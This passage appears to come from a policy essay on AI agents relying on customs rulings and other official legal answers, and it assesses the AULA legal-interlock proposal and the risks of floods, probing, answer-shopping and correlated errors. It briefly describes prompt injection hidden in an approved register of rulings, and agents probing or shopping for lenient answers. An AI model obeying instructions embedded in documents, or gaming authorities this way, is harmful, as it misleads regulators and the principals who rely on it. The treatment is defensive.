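| Sensor measures air and sends readings | Met | Met | Met |
| Sensor works when the lamp is off | Met | Failed | Met |
| Lamp software 2.0 to 2.9 | Met | Failed (3.0) | Met |
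| Matches the letter in other respects | Met | Met | Unknown |
| Result | Covered | Not covered | Doubtful |

The goods in the second consignment are identical to the lamp in the ruling, so the agent declares them as measuring instruments and cites the ruling without consulting anyone.

Before the third consignment left the factory, the manufacturer installed software that saves power by switching the sensor off with the lamp. The ruling no longer applies, and customs has never considered this version, so the lamp heading may not be correct either. The agent tells the manager this, and the manager can pay the $12,000 duty under the lamp heading, protest it and ask customs for a new ruling.

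The lamps in the fourth consignment have a socket for charging a phone, but the ruling letter describes a lamp without one. The agent may think the socket is very unlikely to change the tariff heading, and it is probably right, but customs applies a ruling only to identical goods. If the agent applied the ruling anyway and was wrong, the importer could face a $24,000 penalty. The agent therefore sends the manager the two descriptions side by side. If customs later confirms that a charging socket makes no difference, it can add this to the record so that agents don't have to ask again.

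### When a model update is a material fact

Replacing the import agent's AI model does not change the lamp, so it cannot end the ruling's protection. But some official answers depend on what the AI does. The Phantom letter, for instance, requires the company's wallet software to stay passive. If an update let the software choose where to send a user's order, Phantom would break that condition even if its lawyers and managers had done nothing.

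The system that Blycha and colleagues propose treats an unauthorised learning update as grounds for revoking an agent's authority. This is a sensible precaution for an agent's permissions, but if it applied to every legal answer, a company would lose its protection with each update, even one that only fixed a spelling mistake. It seems better to make the answer depend on a condition about the software's behaviour, such as "the software does not choose the route of an order", and to test that condition after each update.

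Tests can provide evidence that the software meets such a condition, but they cannot prove it. If the updated software handles 200 test orders without once choosing a route, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 1.5 per cent. With no failures in n independent trials, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n. At 10,000 orders a day, there could still be up to 150 breaches daily. The regulator would have to decide whether this is good enough and state the required test in its answer.

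The importer should also test a new model before letting it apply old rulings, since the new model may interpret the conditions differently. The importer can rerun shipments with known results, including the one with the charging socket, and check that the agent still stops where it should.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which Blycha and colleagues propose, is a detailed plan for connecting agents to the law as they work. It requires a public register that links each agent to a legal person. That person governs the agent through contracts and mandates, written partly in ordinary language and partly in code. Before the agent does anything with legal consequences, a separate program called the legal interlock checks the act against those documents and reaches one of four verdicts:

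- Allow.
- Deny.
- Escalate, which sends the act to the responsible person.
- Forward, which passes it to another control system, such as the one that the parties' contract names.

The interlock escalates questions itself, so the agent cannot hide one from its principal by failing to escalate it. The responsible person approves one exact act, and the interlock allows only that act under the approval. An AI component may learn from the person's past decisions, but only to be stricter. It can deny an act or ask for another approval, but it can never turn a refusal into permission. If the person keeps approving the same kind of act, the component can suggest a new rule, which the person must approve.

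That one-way restriction would suit the ruling record. If the written conditions missed a possible problem with the charging socket, software could flag it, but it could not decide by itself that the socket was harmless.

AULA works less well for questions that nobody expected. The interlock escalates an act if the documents require it or cannot resolve the matter. If the importer's mandate had allowed any declaration for goods worth less than $300,000, the interlock would have let the first sensor lamp through, because the mandate did not mention sensors. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the clauses do not constrain what they omit. The agent would therefore have to recognise the open question itself. The responsible person would still have to apply to customs for a ruling, since a quick escalation inside the company does not produce one.

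Blycha and colleagues claim that AULA's design prevents particular failures, but they say these claims still need a formal specification and an account of possible attacks. Simulations comparing AULA with existing controls are under way at a supercomputing centre, but the team has published no results.

The closest evidence they cite comes from Flinders University in Australia, where researchers put a layer of fixed rules between users and four leading AI models that advised on government matters. The layer checked sources, required citations, and refused high-risk questions or sent them to a person. It improved every model across about 12,600 scored answers, and the source and citation checks accounted for 39 to 97 per cent of the improvement. But the researchers tested single answers, and they exclude agents from their recommendations.

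A related study found a risk that applies directly to a store of official rulings. Telling the model that every document in an approved register was authoritative made it more likely to obey malicious instructions hidden in one of them. An extra integrity check fixed the affected cases. The import agent should likewise verify each record's signature and treat a ruling's text as information about a lamp, never as instructions to the agent.

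### Rules written as code

Some governments publish rules that software can run, a practice known as Rules as Code. Blycha and colleagues trace it to a New Zealand programme in 2018, although researchers had already written the British Nationality Act as a computer program in 1986. France's public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law in a language called Catala, which places each piece of code beside the statutory text it implements so lawyers can compare them. The Australian state of New South Wales coded a regulation on community gaming in 2020. Most of this work is still at the pilot stage and covers precise rules, such as who qualifies for a benefit.

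Code could calculate the duty on the lamp once somebody had chosen the heading, but it could not legitimately choose the heading. A programmer who wrote that any article with an independently working sensor is an instrument would be settling an open question without the authority to do so. The code might look neutral, but it would contain the kind of choice that Hart thought officials should make openly.

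A more modest use is to tell agents which version of the law applies. Australia's federal register lets software retrieve legislation as it stood on a chosen date, and the United States offers something similar for federal regulations. However, most registers do not notify software of amendments, and they may publish a change after it takes effect. If an import duty rises on 1 March but the register doesn't show the new rate until 4 March, an agent that files a declaration on 2 March will unknowingly use the old rate. If the agent stores the filing date and the version of the law it used, the importer can later find and correct the affected declarations.

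Rulings should be easier to put into this form than statutes, because a ruling concerns one set of facts and an official has already made the difficult choice. That is a reason to try it, but there is no evidence yet that it works at scale.

### Official answers in seconds

Some agencies already use automated tools to answer legal questions instantly. *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2022) names the US immigration service's "Emma", the education department's "Aidan" and the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant. Such tools answer millions of questions a year, according to Blank and Osofsky's *Automated Agencies*. They choose among prewritten texts based on what a person types, as Lawsky explains in *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect*.

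The main criticism of these tools is that they make the law look simpler than it is. In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2025) use the title word to mean explaining complicated law clearly without either mentioning the complications or changing the law to remove them. In an earlier article on automated legal guidance, they argue that simplexity has more influence in an automated tool than in a leaflet, partly because the tool gives each person an individual answer. Blank and Osofsky (2023) found that Emma simplified technical information, answered questions too narrowly and left out guidance on how officials use their discretion.

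The errors can favour or disadvantage taxpayers. Cauble (2025), in *Exceptional Cases*, repeats Blank and Osofsky's example of a recent graduate who asks the Interactive Tax Assistant whether the cost of an MBA is deductible and may get an overly favourable answer. She notes that people misled by informal guidance have little legal relief. A review in Jotwell adds that simplified answers do not always favour taxpayers and can treat different groups of them unequally.

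An agent that consulted such a tool would get a fast answer with little or no protection. It might also conclude that the question was easy because the tool had left out the difficulty. Simplification helps people who lack the time to read the tax code, but an agent can read the whole rule and its exceptions. An official service for agents should give the legal basis for each answer, state whether the user may rely on it, and say when the law is unsettled. Until such a service exists, the agent should treat a tool's answer as only one piece of evidence of the authority's view.

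In *The Inequity of Informal Guidance* (2021), Blank and Osofsky consider including warnings and references to the formal law in informal guidance, and changing the rules on when taxpayers may rely on such guidance. In a later post on automation at federal agencies, they argue that people should have some legal protection when an automated system misleads them. Their research on these systems covered 2019 to 2023, so newer ones may have different faults. The case for stronger protection does not depend on which faults a system has, because an agency that wants people to use its system can fairly bear some of the risk when the system is wrong.

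### Judges drawn at random

Courts could settle some questions for all agents at once, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect pressure on judges to grow as agents take on more important work. They therefore propose that panels of trial judges drawn at random from around the United States hear such disputes first.

The proposal is modeled on an existing procedure in which three judges hear certain election cases. It goes further than that procedure, because the chief judge of the regional appeals court currently selects two of the three.

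A panel is good at filtering out rare views, but it cannot correct a common mistake. If one judge in ten would decide a case eccentrically, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen judges would do so is 2.8 per cent, assuming that they decide independently. On the same assumption, if 60 per cent of judges would get the answer wrong, a majority of the panel would be wrong 64.8 per cent of the time.

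Selecting the panel at random also prevents a litigant from choosing a friendly judge. It doesn't reduce delay or remove the need for a real dispute between opponents, so such a panel suits a few important questions about what all agents may do, rather than a single case like the lamp.

### Too many questions

The most obvious danger is that agents would send more questions than the authorities can answer. If the agents of 10,000 importers each sent one question a week, US customs would receive 520,000 a year, about 35 to 52 times the number of rulings it was issuing when the Supreme Court decided *Mead*. Even a small excess would cause delays. If an office can answer 1,250 requests a month but receives 1,500, it will have a backlog of 3,000 after a year, and new applicants will wait more than two months longer.

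Most of these questions need not reach customs. Customs could require each applicant to show that it had searched the published rulings and that a named person had checked the facts. If 40 importers asked about nearly identical lamps, customs could publish one answer for all of them, as Australia's class rulings do for a whole group. A fee would discourage careless requests, but it would burden small firms most. The IRS already charges less for some additional requests that are substantially identical, which is a fairer way to charge for bulk questions.

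Under AULA, each organisation limits how many questions its own agents may escalate. If they exceed the limit, the interlock narrows what they can do or requires a second approver. An agent that copies itself cannot approve its copies' requests or increase the number of questions allowed. This would protect reviewers, but it could stop an honest importer whose supplier had just redesigned 50 products, so the importer would need a way to raise the limit quickly.

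Customs has handled thousands of requests a year without charging for rulings, which is some evidence that large-scale answering is possible. The claim that search requirements, shared answers or escalation limits would contain demand from agents is supported only by argument.

### Probing for the edge of a rule

An agent could also ask about many hypothetical products to find out where a rule stops applying. Suppose 1,000 possible designs are arranged from the most lamp-like to the most instrument-like, and customs' answer changes at one point in the series. Ten well-chosen questions are enough to find that point, because each one halves the range. The importer could then build the cheapest device that qualifies for the zero duty.

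People are entitled to know what the law requires, including where a rule stops, and US courts have long allowed importers to design goods to qualify for a lower duty. The harm comes when somebody satisfies the test without making the kind of product it was meant to identify. Ford imported Transit Connect vans with rear seats so that they would count as passenger vehicles, then removed the seats after the vans cleared customs. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that they were cargo vans, which carried a duty of 25 per cent instead of 2.5. In 2024, Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle related claims.

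Existing rules make this kind of probing difficult. The IRS generally refuses hypothetical questions, and EU customs authorities must reject an application for a classification decision the applicant does not intend to use. A signed statement of intention would make false requests riskier. Officials can also explain the purpose behind an answer, so an applicant cannot treat a single measurement as the whole test.

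These safeguards work because a person reviews each request. An automated tool that answered anonymous questions for free would lack them, and an agent could send it ten questions in a second. The agency would have to identify users, limit related questions and look for patterns. Authorities' experience with human applicants supports the restrictions on hypothetical requests, but it is debatable whether those restrictions would stop a patient agent that spread its questions across several companies.

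### Shopping for a lenient answer

Companies already look for the official most likely to agree with them. For example, a trader may apply for binding tariff information in several EU countries and use the most favourable answer, which EU customs officials call "BTI shopping". An agent could do this with less effort, since it can prepare an application for every country in minutes. It could also test different descriptions of the lamp until it found the most persuasive one. The risk is greater if the authority uses a language model to prepare its decisions, because researchers have shown that small changes of wording can reverse a model's legal answer.

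The EU responds by making repeated applications inadmissible and keeping all the decisions in a shared database. If the holder of a decision has already applied for the same goods in another country, the second authority must reject the application. The decision also binds the holder, which also helps. In the United States, an applicant for a customs ruling must say whether it knows of any customs office that has considered the same transaction, and the IRS asks about earlier requests that the applicant withdrew.

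The answer record could include the same information, so that later officials see every earlier attempt. Authorities could also assign requests at random among qualified officials. The rules show that authorities take shopping seriously and have practical ways to limit it, but not how much still goes on. A company can avoid the rules by applying through an affiliate, so an authority would have to match requests by product as well as by applicant.

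### One mistake in every agent

If thousands of agents follow the same answer, a mistake in it affects them all. Suppose 1,000 importers have to classify the same lamp, and each importer's agent has a 10 per cent chance of choosing the wrong heading. If the errors are independent, about 100 importers will get it wrong, and the number will almost always be between 70 and 130. If they all follow one official answer that has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong declarations falls to 20, but there is a 2 per cent chance that all 1,000 are wrong.

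A shared answer therefore reduces the average number of errors but increases the damage in the worst case. That damage is more serious when it cannot be undone, as with injuries from a thousand unsafe products, than when customs can refund the duty.

Without an official answer, agents might all make the same mistake anyway, and no official could correct it. Many agents run on the same few AI models, and in one test, three leading models agreed with one another much more often than with the court. A published record at least gives everybody one place to look for the correction. If agents renew their copies every week, most will stop relying on a withdrawn answer within seven days.

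There is evidence of correlated errors, though it comes from older models. The claim that a revocation would reach agents quickly still rests only on the system's design. An authority could reduce the risk by first applying a new answer to a small number of shipments and having a second official review the results before extending it to everyone.

### Who controls the answers

The more agents rely on official answers, the more power goes to the people who write them. An official who chooses a heading for the sensor lamp may indirectly set the price of every similar lamp in the country. Kolt warns that legal doctrine could become more centralised, more brittle and easier for AI agents to manipulate. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. If every agent immediately accepts every answer, nobody brings the cases in which courts would find that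 an answer was wrong.

The best safeguard is the right to disagree without breaking the law. An importer can pay the duty customs demands, protest it and sue for a refund. An agent should therefore tell its principal about a strong contrary argument even when a ruling settles how to file. Authorities could publish their reasons, invite comments before an answer covers a whole industry, and let answers expire unless renewed. Judges drawn at random would be a further check on the most important questions.

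Mead kept contesting the classification of its day planners and eventually won, and the EU's highest court upheld an order against Apple despite Ireland's rulings. Both cases took years and involved companies that could afford lawyers. The right to sue is of little use to a small importer with a $12,000 overpayment unless other importers share the cost.

Whoever runs the software can also gain power. A company that stores rulings, writes their conditions as code and decides which agents may read them could influence thousands of filings without issuing any rulings itself. Blycha and colleagues want AULA's register to be independent of the companies that operate AI, but they have not settled whether it must also be independent of those that run the control systems. Incentives provide a strong argument for separating these roles, but nobody has tested it for AI agents.

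### Officials who approve what an AI drafted

An authority that faces more requests will be tempted to let AI draft its answers for an official to read and sign. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* warns that systems which guide officials through decisions also affect the record that a court later reviews. If the software never shows an official the arguments for the lamp heading, they may be missing from the file too. The article calls the result "invisible policymaking" because design choices can decide many cases without public notice or comment.

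The danger is greater if an importer's agent writes the request and a similar model drafts the reply. Blycha and colleagues cite research showing that language models recognise their own output and score it higher than other models' output. The official might then be the only independent reader, and the experiment with Claude Code's testers suggests that a tired reader may catch little.

AULA would record the name of the person who gives each approval. That makes a careless approval easier to trace, but Blycha and colleagues admit that their system does not control how well the person thinks. The named official could simply end up taking the blame for the software's mistake.

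The importer's safeguards for its own manager would help here too, such as having officials form a view before they see the draft and planting occasional errors in drafts. The authority could use a different model from the applicant's. It could also have officials decide a random sample of requests without AI and compare their answers with the AI-assisted ones. If the two sets began to differ, the authority would know that the software was changing its policy.

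The evidence that people approve too readily is much stronger than the evidence that these remedies work. An authority should try the remedies on classification rulings that it can easily reverse before it lets AI draft answers that bind a whole industry.
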